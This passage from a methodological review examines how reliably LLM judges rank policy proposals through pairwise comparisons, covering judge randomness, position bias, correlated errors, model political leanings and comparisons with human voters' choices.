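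The share falls in their model only because new items extend the scale, so 100 items cover about ten times the range that 10 items do. In a consultation, new proposals will mostly lie within the existing range, so an organiser shouldn't expect ζ to rise as the list grows. A flat ζ is no reason to abandon Bradley–Terry.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest starting with a small complete tournament. If ζ is high but two rankings disagree, the organiser needs more comparisons. If ζ is low, they argue, more data won't help. But more data does help when the cycles come from random variation in how the judge compares similar proposals, because repeated comparisons average it out. Running the small tournament twice would help identify these cases, since cycles that appear only once are probably noise, while those that appear both times probably reflect a stable quirk of the judge.

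### Asking the same judge again

Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that a judge can change its verdicts from run to run even when organisers set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Four judges each evaluated the same answers from ten language models ten times at this setting, through Google's cloud service. On the 500-prompt Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts from run to run, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

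Despite Gemini's changes, its top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable. Their top three or top five contained different models in about half the pairs of runs Ayyagari compared.

Even Gemini's stability may not carry over to proposals. Each language model in this test had hundreds of answers, so changed verdicts could largely cancel out. A proposal with ten comparisons is far more sensitive to each verdict. Changing one moves an average proposal by about 70 Elo points.

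Repeating a comparison makes its result more stable but takes many calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used 50 trials per question as its reference. To have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of those 50 trials, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini needed 11 repeats on average, and 15 on the most variable questions. For most of a long list, it would be better to compare each proposal with 11 different opponents, which also averages out the judge's randomness and makes the rating depend less on which opponents the proposal happened to meet. Repeats are worthwhile when a few particular pairs decide the outcome.

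### Close pairs and far pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about overall inconsistency. Most of it occurs on *close pairs*, two items of nearly equal strength, where it does little harm to the ranking. They think a judge's handling of *far pairs*, two items of very different strength, matters more.

They start from a property of the Bradley–Terry model:

log P(A beats B) − log P(B beats A) = θ_A − θ_B

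The right-hand side is about 0.12 for a gap of 20 Elo points and 2.3 for a gap of 400. Under the model, a reversed verdict is therefore ordinary noise when the two proposals are rated close together, and strong evidence that the judge made a mistake when they are far apart.

A reversed verdict between two proposals far apart in quality is more surprising than one between close proposals, but not necessarily more damaging. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks by win rate, so any reversal moves exactly one win from one proposal to another. Random reversals on close pairs go both ways and tend to cancel. If they do make two neighbours swap places in a list of 100, only one of the 4,950 pairs ends up in the wrong order. Reversals on far pairs mostly move wins from strong proposals to weak ones. This narrows the gaps between ratings, so the remaining noise can reorder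 more of the list.

Brocai and Becker checked the argument with simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time. The judges differed only in which pairs they and humans disagreed on, and those that disagreed mostly on far pairs produced much worse rankings.

They then tested six real judges on two collections of 200 texts that people had rated. One contained reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained student essays marked from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for the reading passages. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in the human ratings, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest.

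| Judge | Same verdict after swap, close pairs | Same verdict after swap, far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 91% of close pairs when the two proposals swapped places, yet its ranking was almost as accurate as GPT-5.4 nano's, which changed only 28% of its verdicts on such pairs. The two most accurate judges were less consistent on close pairs than GPT-5.4 nano.

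Across all 12 combinations of judge and collection, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, 0.56 with overall consistency (not statistically significant), and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

This is good evidence that consistency on far pairs is a better guide to accuracy than overall consistency, but weak evidence that overall consistency is a poor guide. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, and they come from only six judges. Pooling the collections also hides a difference between them. When the correlation between overall consistency and accuracy is calculated for each collection from the published figures, it is about 0.83 for the essays and 0.37 for the reading passages.

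Using their measure in a consultation also requires knowing which pairs are far apart. Brocai and Becker took this from human ratings, which a new list of proposals won't have. An organiser could create some such pairs by pairing serious proposals with ones that several staff members independently consider unworkable. A judge that reverses its verdicts on those pairs isn't fit to rank the rest.

### When only the top five count

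Brocai and Becker measure harm by rank correlation, which gives every pair on the list equal weight. This can understate the harm when a consultation funds only the top five proposals. Swapping fifth and sixth place on a list of 100 lowers Kendall's τ by just 0.0004, but it replaces one of the five funded proposals.

Statisticians treat this as a separate problem. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) defines the task as finding the K strongest items by comparing a random selection of pairs. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of comparisons this takes, which depends on the strengths of the particular items. The order within the top five doesn't matter, nor does the order among the losers. The hard part is separating the proposals just above the cut-off from those just below it.

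New Jersey's AI task force faced a version of this problem when it took the top five solutions in each area. Suppose an area has 73 ideas, about the average for the workers' problem areas, and their strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 Elo points. The fifth and sixth best ideas would then typically be about 15 points apart. With random pairing and an unbiased judge, the ratings would put these two in the right order about 53% of the time after ten comparisons each, 60% after 100 and 79% after 1,000.

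If the organiser just wants five good policies, a mistake here does little harm. An idea rated 15 points lower would still win 48% of its comparisons against the higher-rated one, so Brocai and Becker's argument holds. But two equally strong proposals can be completely different. If fifth place is a training fund and sixth place is a limit on workplace surveillance, random noise could determine which policy the state adopts. That is also unfair to the person whose proposal loses. Pokharel and colleagues raise the same concern about homeless services, where a household's place in the queue could depend on how the software resolves contradictory verdicts.

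A judge's errors on close pairs may not be random. Brocai and Becker consider a judge that gets far pairs right but uses an irrelevant rule, such as length, to settle close ones. They rate it much better than a judge with the opposite pattern. That rating is correct for a whole list, but finalists are often close to each other, so the irrelevant rule would help pick the winners.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for confident writing was worth about 120 Elo points on research papers. A similar effect on proposals would be eight times the gap between fifth and sixth place in the example. Because the judge would favour confident writing consistently, neither ζ nor repeated runs would reveal the bias. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when the items are closely matched.

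Pairwise comparison seems better suited to this final choice than direct marking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers. The judge's direct scores tied on 60% of pairs and identified the better answer 60.5% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Comparing the two answers side by side cut ties to 4% and raised accuracy to 80.6%. With four candidates, there was a tie for the top direct score 99% of the time. Huang and Zhou's direct marks also tied at the top, even though they ranked the full sample of conference papers about as well as Elo did.

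An organiser could therefore hold a separate final. Ten finalists make 45 pairs, and running each pair ten times in each order takes 900 calls. Each finalist would have 180 comparisons and a 95% confidence interval of about 50 points either way, or wider if there are sources of error besides the judge's randomness. The final would separate a clear favourite from the rest, but not two proposals 15 points apart.

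The final also makes it easy to check for cycles. If ten proposals were equally good and the judge picked winners at random, ζ would average 0.25. If the result is near that figure, the order of the finalists is essentially arbitrary, and the organiser should present them to the decision-makers as an unranked group.

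## How the mix of raters changes the result

A ranking can depend on who the judges are, even when each one is perfectly consistent. Suppose three groups of judges rank three proposals. The table shows two versions of the *rater pool*, which is the full set of judges and the share of verdicts each group supplies.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share ranking A, B, C | 40% | 45% |
| Share ranking B, C, A | 35% | 25% |
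| Share ranking C, A, B | 25% | 30% |
| Win rate of A | 52.5% | 60% |
| Win rate of B | 55% | 47.5% |
| Win rate of C | 42.5% | 42.5% |

In Pool 1, A wins 65% of its comparisons with B, because the A-B-C and C-A-B groups both prefer A to B. A wins 40% of its comparisons with C, so its overall win rate is 52.5%, and B ranks first with 55%. Shifting a tenth of the verdicts from the B-C-A group to the other two puts A first. Every pair is compared equally often, so Bradley–Terry gives the same rankings.

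In both pools, different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. Each judge has a ζ of 1, so testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the cycle. Whichever proposal ranks first, a majority prefers one of the others. In Pool 1, for example, B wins even though 65% of the judges prefer A to B.

When people vote, each group's share of the comparisons at least reflects who took part. With AI judges, the organiser sets each model's share, perhaps without meaning to, by sending most comparisons to the cheapest model.

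### Many copies of one model are not many voters

Adding more raters helps only if they bring new information. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge about 500 pairs of chatbot answers three times each, and it gave the same verdict on a pair every time. Adding more copies of that judge would therefore add no information.

Different models fall somewhere between identical copies and independent voters. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent raters:

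effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the average vote. It ranges from 1 at ρ = 0, where all n raters count in full, to n at ρ = 1, where they count as one. At ρ = 0.5, nine judges count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges, and ninety count as 1.98. However many judges are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

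Measuring ρ requires an answer key, because judges also agree when they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers where one answer in each pair is known to be better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product data for online shops.

| Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
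|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 developers (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 small open models, 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models and 5 small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Using judges from several developers helps less than expected. In Kohli's main test, on whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been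 unanimously wrong.

Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and larger still for pairs of accurate models.

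Some of the high correlation among leading models may come from mistakes in the answer key. The three models Hossain and colleagues tested were right about 92% of the time, so the correlation is based on few errors. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, three judges with the same measured accuracy and completely independent errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.3. That would explain a good part of the measured 0.56, but not all.

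A high effective number also doesn't make a pool accurate. A hundred judges that tossed coins would count as a hundred independent raters but produce a meaningless ranking. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding small open models to the leading models GPT, Claude and Grok doubled the effective number but lowered the majority vote's accuracy on RewardBench pairs from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, adding them raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. Kohli's best single judge was more accurate on RewardBench than the nine-judge majority (95.5% against 92.7%), but an organiser would need an answer key to identify that judge.

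Correlation between judges is more certain to distort the confidence intervals. Suppose ten judges with ρ = 0.21 each compare a proposal with the same ten opponents. Treating the 100 verdicts as independent gives an interval of about ±68 Elo points, but the correct interval is about ±115. In samples of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake produced a spurious "significant" difference up to 28% of the time. The organiser can avoid it by bootstrapping whole pairs, with all the judges' verdicts on each, instead of single verdicts.

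### How much variety personas add

An easier way to diversify the pool is to give one model many personas, such as a nurse, a shopkeeper and a retired engineer. *Ranking with Agents* (Gasquez, 2025) describes Arbitron, a tool that ranks any list through pairwise votes by agents with different personas, tools and underlying models. In one test, agents ranked ten Wikipedia articles by page views. Three agents built on small models reached a Kendall's τ of 0.20 with the true order, and ten such agents reached 0.15. With stronger models, three agents reached 0.16 and ten reached 0.12. More agents didn't help, but the test is too small to show much. The τ of a random order of ten items has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so all four scores are within the range of chance.

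Persona prompts can also make a judge less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models mark answers as right or wrong with personas such as a strict or a lenient marker. The best-trained judges barely changed, but the lenient persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10 percentage points. When Phi-4-mini wrote out long reasoning, the strict persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. These questions had right answers, so the persona should not have changed the verdict, whereas a shopkeeper and a nurse might reasonably disagree about a bus-lane proposal.

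However, disagreement between personas may come from the model's stereotypes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cites several studies in which personas led models to give stereotyped answers, and *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that persona prompting was the most erratic of the methods it compared for reproducing demographic groups' answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether a new prompt adds as much variety as a new model. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families, so another prompt added less variety than another family. Hossain and colleagues compared a prompt asking for a direct comparison with one asking for separate marks. On one dataset, the same model's judgments under the two prompts were more correlated than those of different models, but on RewardBench they were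 slightly less correlated. Changing the task this way alters the prompt more than adding "you are a nurse" does, so the results don't show that personas would have the same effect.

An organiser can test this by giving each persona the same few hundred pairs twice. If the nurse persona's verdicts match its own earlier ones more often than they match the shopkeeper's, the persona adds a stable difference of opinion. Otherwise it adds only noise, which would also lower ρ and make the pool look more diverse than it is.

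Some viewpoints may be missing from every available model. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and AI marking of Thai bar exam essays. On a point that the marking rules left open, one of the three human examiners disagreed with the other two. None of the 26 AI judges shared that examiner's reading, so changing the mix of those judges could not have added it to the result.

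### Models differ on policy

The choice of model matters most where models differ politically. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's 2026 election. They asked each model to write 77 kinds of text, such as essays, speeches and social-media posts, about each of 107 policy propositions, taken mostly from websites that match voters with parties. Another model then rated each text's support for the proposition on a scale from −2 to +2.

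Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral supported much the same propositions. Claude's scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the other five models, and Gemini's were about the same. Grok's average was only 0.63, mostly because of migration, crime and gender:

| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
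| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

ChatGPT's model differed in another way: it wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions. If it is just as non-committal when judging, it will declare more ties and have less influence on the ranking than a model that gives as many verdicts but fewer ties.

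These scores don't directly predict how the models would rank proposals. A request to write about why Sweden should adopt the euro invites a supportive text, and no model mostly opposed any proposition when the researchers didn't specify a side. The researchers also hadn't finished checking the AI ratings against human ones. The gaps between models are more informative than the scores, since every model received the same requests. These gaps suggest that a larger share of Grok raters would move a burqa ban up the list and a third legal gender down.

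*PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored their politics from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not distinguishable from the centre, and its scores varied far more between scenarios than those of most other models. A pool with one judge from each model would look balanced by company, but seven of its eight judges would lean liberal.

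What counts as a political lean depends on the country, though. In Bruinsma and colleagues' study, the centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. A model's stance can also change with the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with several prompting strategies. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral on 19, and changing the prompt's language had the strongest effect. A city that plans to judge proposals in Swedish should therefore test its judges in Swedish, with its own instructions.

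### Replacing or updating a judge

Han and Kim give the most direct evidence of what happens when an organiser replaces the judge. They took 4,000 human-judged chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had five models judge each one in both orders. They then used each judge's verdicts to produce a separate ranking of the nine chatbots.

The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means they put 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in a different order. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, τ was 0.67 (6 pairs), and for GPT-6 Luna it was 0.17 (15 pairs), although Luna ran with its reasoning switched off. Opus is a larger model than Haiku from the same company, but its ranking was further from the voters'. Opus might still have been the better judge of quality, since the votes measured only what users liked.

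With nine chatbots, a few random errors can change τ a great deal, but the judges also had different systematic preferences. Opus gave Anthropic's chatbots a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than the voters did, and Haiku about 10 points lower. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove such differences. Han and Kim sampled up to 100 verdicts at a time on each of 23 pairs where the voters had a clear favourite. Opus's verdicts did not settle on the voters' choice for 8 of the pairs, and Luna's did not for 16.

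The choice of judges matters even more if submitters use AI to write their proposals. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers written by other models from the same families. On average, a family's answers won 6.7 percentage points more often with a judge from that family than with the other judges, equivalent to about 47 Elo points. Żatuchin's much smaller estimate was for models judging their own writing. Awuni and colleagues tested model families from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ for newer ones. Changing the mix of judges on their panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal shares.

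A judge can also change while its name stays the same, so Bruinsma and colleagues recorded exact version identifiers. *POW* (2025) found large differences between versions of the same company's models. On its economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored −6.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro −1.9, and Gemini 2.0 Flash −5.1. GPT-4o was near the centre, while GPT-5-mini was clearly left-wing.

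The safest approach is to keep one fixed version of the model throughout, which is easiest with an open model on the organiser's own computers. If the version has to change, the organiser can compare the rankings that the old and new versions produce from the same sample of pairs before continuing. This need not cost much, as Han and Kim paid about $157 for roughly 60,000 responses.

### Weighting judges by their reliability

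If judges differ in quality, equal shares waste information. Two methods from early 2026 estimate each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone, without human labels. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend Bradley–Terry with a number r for each judge:

P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(θ_A − θ_B)))

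A judge with a high r reliably picks the stronger proposal even when the gap is small, while a judge with r = 0 picks at random. The software estimates every r and θ together, so a judge gets a high r when its verdicts closely fit the common ranking.

Xu and colleagues used a weighted method to rank 20 chatbots from ten judges' verdicts. The correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.970 under ordinary Bradley–Terry to 0.996, and GPT-4 moved from third to first, where people had placed it. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the weighted ranking did better than the unweighted one (0.92 against 0.83). That comparison is less convincing because the reference ranking came from the same weighted method applied to more data.

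The method can detect a useless judge. It gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which almost always picked the first text in Liu and colleagues' data, an r of 0.05, compared with 3.5 for the best judge. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, ordinary Bradley–Terry assigned greater confidence to wrong ratings as data accumulated.

The other method, from *Who can we trust?*, applies the same idea to the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. With eight small open models judging summaries, it raised the average correlation with human marks from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. On chatbot conversations, the method improved three of four quality measures by about 2 points and made the fourth slightly worse. These gains are small, but an organiser without human labels wouldn't know to pick Gemma.

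A single reliability score per judge may also be too crude. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary stuck to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. *Who can we trust?* estimated separate scores for each quality measure but found almost no benefit, so the evidence conflicts. A model could plausibly be better at judging transport proposals than housing ones.

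Both methods have a more serious problem when judges disagree about values, because they assume that one true ranking exists and treat departures from it as noise. Suppose eight judges pick A over B 75% of the time, and two judges with different priorities pick B 75% of the time. If all verdicts count equally, A wins 65% of them and leads by about 108 Elo points. A reliability model gives the two dissenters an r of zero, because no positive value fits their verdicts. Their verdicts then have no effect on the ranking, and A's lead grows to 191 points.

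A decisive minority can have the opposite effect. If two judges pick A 90% of the time and the other eight pick B 65% of the time, B wins 54% of all verdicts. But the reliability model puts A first and gives the eight an r of zero, because the two decisive judges are easier to fit. That makes sense if the eight can't see which proposal is better, but not if they understand both proposals and find the choice difficult.

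*Who can we trust?* acknowledges that its method can't tell a consistent but biased majority from a minority that is right. Its learned reliability scores had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles, but only 0.72 with agreement with people. Xu and colleagues also warn that r measures fit to the estimated ranking, not correctness. Judges that share a consistent bias, such as favouring longer proposals, could therefore get high weights.

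Both methods also treat the judges' errors as independent, so a group of similar models can appear reliable just by agreeing with each other. Kohli tried other ways of weighting judges, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights. The stable weightings closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Reliability weights are reasonable when the judges are meant to assess merit, particularly for catching judges whose choices are close to random. They don't suit a simulated public, in which each group's influence should depend on its share of the population. An organiser simulating a public can still use reliability scores to find broken judges, remove them by hand, and keep the planned shares for the rest.

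### When proposals face different judges

Even if every model supplies the same share of verdicts overall, the mix of judges can vary widely between proposals. This can bias results in the same way as an uneven order of presentation. Suppose one model picks a proposal 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. If the first model judges 80% of the proposal's comparisons, the proposal wins 56% of them instead of the 50% it would win if both models judged it equally often, which gives it a false lead of about 42 Elo points.

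Random assignment can still give a proposal an uneven mix of raters. With two models and ten comparisons per proposal, about 11% of proposals will have eight or more comparisons judged by the same model. Late submissions are at greater risk because an updated or replacement model may judge all of them.

Failed requests can also unbalance the assignment of judges to proposals. In Bruinsma and colleagues' data, DeepSeek returned a blank answer to 7% of prompts and refused about another 3%, while Mistral returned no blanks and refused 0.1%. If one model's refusals cluster on migration or policing, other models will determine how those proposals rank. The organiser should therefore count missing verdicts by topic as well as by model.

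Awuni and colleagues avoided the problem with a fully crossed design, in which every judge compares every pair in both orders. Their 194 prompts, 6 pairs of model families, 2 orders and 4 judges made 9,312 comparisons, with the same number for each combination of judge and family. A long list of proposals would require far more comparisons. A smaller version of the design gives each proposal the same number of comparisons from each model but lets the opponents vary.

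Balancing the assignment also matters for reliability models. Xu and colleagues assume in their proofs that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair, and leave very uneven designs to future work. If the assignment is already uneven, the organiser can fit separate ratings for each AI model and average them with weights chosen in advance. Each model then has its intended influence on every proposal, regardless of how many verdicts it gave. This works only if each model has made enough comparisons to rank the whole list.

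### Leaving out one model at a time

A leave-one-out test shows how much a ranking depends on any one judge. The organiser removes all of one model's verdicts, refits the ratings, and repeats this for each model. The test needs no further calls to the models because the verdicts are already saved.

*AlienBench* (2026), which ranks language models by the novelty of their writing, used this test and counted the ranking as stable if its Spearman correlation with the full ranking stayed at 0.9 or above. It fixed this threshold in advance, which is good practice because it stops an organiser from deciding afterwards that whatever result they got was acceptable.

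But a correlation of 0.9 is far too lenient a threshold for a shortlist. On a list of 100 proposals, swapping the top five with the next five still gives a correlation of 0.998. An organiser who will fund five proposals should count how many of the five change each time the mix of raters changes, and name any proposal whose place depends on a single model.

Removing one of five judges who gave equal numbers of verdicts also removes a fifth of the data, so some change in the ranking is inevitable. To allow for this, the organiser can repeatedly remove a random fifth of all the verdicts instead and see how much the ranking usually changes. If removing Grok changes three of the top five proposals and removing a random fifth usually changes one, Grok's preferences probably explain much of the difference.

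An organiser who tests the ranking by removing judges should remove closely related models together. If the pool has three Claude models, removing only one leaves two similar judges that keep the ranking much the same. The test also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because the ranking will hardly change whichever judge the organiser removes.

In Pool 1, the test gives a different winner depending on which group is left out. C comes first without the A-B-C group, A without the B-C-A group, and B without the C-A-B group. An organiser who gets a result like this has to decide how much each group should count and explain that choice when publishing the ranking.

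## How far AI rankings of proposals match those of people

An AI ranking can stay the same whichever model the organiser leaves out and still differ greatly from the ranking people would produce. Checking this requires data on people's own choices among the same proposals. Few policy studies have such data, and most of those test whether an agent can substitute for a voter, which is a different skill from recognising a good policy.

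### Brazilian voters and their AI stand-ins

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on the website Brazucracia saw two policies at a time and picked the one they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula da Silva, Jair Bolsonaro and Ciro Gomes, and ranged from curbing tax evasion to privatising state companies. 267 people made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict these choices. They described each participant's sex, age group, education, political orientation and location in a sentence or two, followed by a pair of policies and the one the person picked. They then *fine-tuned* six models, continuing their training on the examples from half of the participants. Each pair appeared in both orders to counter position bias.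 Each model then had to predict the choices of the other half.

LLaMA-2 7B did best, getting 76.7% of choices right. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B got between 69% and 71%. BERT, a much smaller and older model, got 51%, about the same as chance.

Without fine-tuning, the models were useless for this task because they always chose whichever policy came first. Fine-tuning only partly fixed this. Although LLaMA-2 was the most accurate model, it chose the same policy in both orders for fewer than 70% of pairs.

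The models had learned more than party loyalty. The researchers compared them with a rule that predicts left-wing participants will always pick policies from Lula's programme and conservatives will always pick Bolsonaro's. They split the choices by the participant's politics and the policy's source, which gave 24 comparisons across the six models, and the models beat the rule in 21. The models also got 65% to 77% of choices right when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

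However, all six models predicted the preferences of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, and the preferences of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without one. This was true even after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group.

Groups whose choices the agents reproduce least accurately lose influence over the ranking. Suppose agents reproduce 80% of liberals' choices but only 65% of conservatives', and their errors are random. The two groups are the same size, every liberal prefers A, and every conservative prefers B. The people are evenly split, but A wins 57.5% of the agents' verdicts, a false lead of about 53 Elo points.

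### Thirteen people and a model

Gudiño and colleagues also asked whether a model could help estimate the whole group's ranking from a small sample. They measured how closely two sets of win rates matched using R², the square of their correlation, which is 100% for a perfect match.

A 5% sample of the participants, about 13 people, made about 430 choices, which gave each policy only about 13 comparisons. The resulting win rates had an R² of about 30% with those of the full group. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the sample, had it predict the choices of another 20% of the participants, and added these predictions to the real votes. R² rose to about 75%, and the correlation from about 0.55 to 0.87.

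This is a large gain from 13 people's votes. For comparison, win rates from two separate groups of 53 real participants had an R² of 72% with each other, although matching another small group is harder than matching the full group. With a 25% sample, the model added only 7 to 10 percentage points, and the researchers consider the method effective only for samples under about 30%.

The model probably helps by generalising from one policy to similar ones. If several people in the sample prefer clean energy to a new fuel-pricing policy, the model can predict that reforestation will also do well. It may have learned little about individuals. The results barely changed when the researchers left out some of the participants' characteristics, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning which policies are popular with nearly everyone. That is enough to estimate an overall ranking, but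 an agent that represents a particular person has to capture where that person's preferences differ from the crowd's.

All six models date from 2022 to 2024, and Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reports the experiment with the same six. The most similar newer test, *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), is less encouraging. It used 90 Chilean policy proposals and 1,991 adults who each made 20 pairwise choices. The language models matched 51% to 61% of people's last two choices, depending on the set-up. A simple predictor, which learned each proposal's popularity from the first 18 choices, did better than any of the language models.

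The Brazilian choices may have been easier to predict, because many of them set a Lula policy against a Bolsonaro one. But Gudiño and colleagues did not report results for a popularity predictor, so it isn't clear how close one would have come to LLaMA-2's 76.7%. An organiser who plans to use agents as stand-ins should first check whether a table of win rates predicts people's choices as well as the agents do. If it does, the agents add cost without improving the predictions.

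### Votes on city budgets

In a participatory budgeting experiment by Yang and colleagues, 180 students in Zurich divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects, and 180 AI agents did the same. The agents used GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, which are now largely outdated.

When everyone picked exactly five projects, GPT-4's overall ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.39 with the students' ranking. LLaMA-2's was −0.04, no better than a random order. The researchers then gave each agent a persona based on one student's survey answers about districts, types of project and cost. This raised GPT-4's τ to 0.54, but it still ordered 63 of the 276 pairs of projects differently from the students.

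Individual agents matched their students less well than the overall ranking suggests. A GPT-4 agent with a persona typically picked about two of its student's five projects, compared with one for an agent choosing at random. This was partly because GPT-4 took the personas too literally. Students gave roughly half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, and GPT-4 gave these projects a larger share.

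Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, ran a much larger test, with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. They produced the 363 elections by replaying American national elections from 2012, 2016 and 2020 and one participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, with different models, ballots, personas and counting rules. The six language models included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

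They compared ballots by checking how many of the preferences in a person's ballot also appeared in the agent's ballot.

| Vote | Options | Average match with the person's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey before the vote | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The American result is less impressive than it looks, because the personas included the voter's party and ideology. The result for the actual vote in Aarau is within the range expected from random guessing. By this measure, a random ballot would match about 3% of a person's preferences if it named one project and about 9% if it named three.

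The agents' winning projects matched people's much better than their ballots did, though how well depended on the counting rule. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. *Equal shares* gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects they voted for, and funds a project if its supporters' shares can cover its cost. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, the match between the agents' winners and people's averaged 69.9%, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares usually funds more projects, which makes a match easier. When the researchers limited it to the same number of winners as the greedy rule, its advantage fell to 22.8%.

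Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair counting rules are resilient to errors by AI voters. But a rule can be resilient because the votes don't matter much. Cheap projects need so little support under equal shares that they win with almost any set of ballots. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters didn't vote. Under such a rule, agents that represent voters poorly can still produce roughly the right winners, so the match reflects the rule more than the quality of the agents. A small neural network trained on the same information about voters did slightly better than the language models.

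An organiser who funds proposals from the top of an Elo list is roughly following the greedy rule, and the agents' results matched the voters' results less closely under that rule.

The agents' preferences also changed with the ballot format, for example when they distributed points among projects instead of approving them. Their choices agreed across formats 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people. This gap is partly artificial because people in the actual Aarau vote filled in only one kind of ballot. The researchers worked out the other kinds from it, so people could not contradict themselves.

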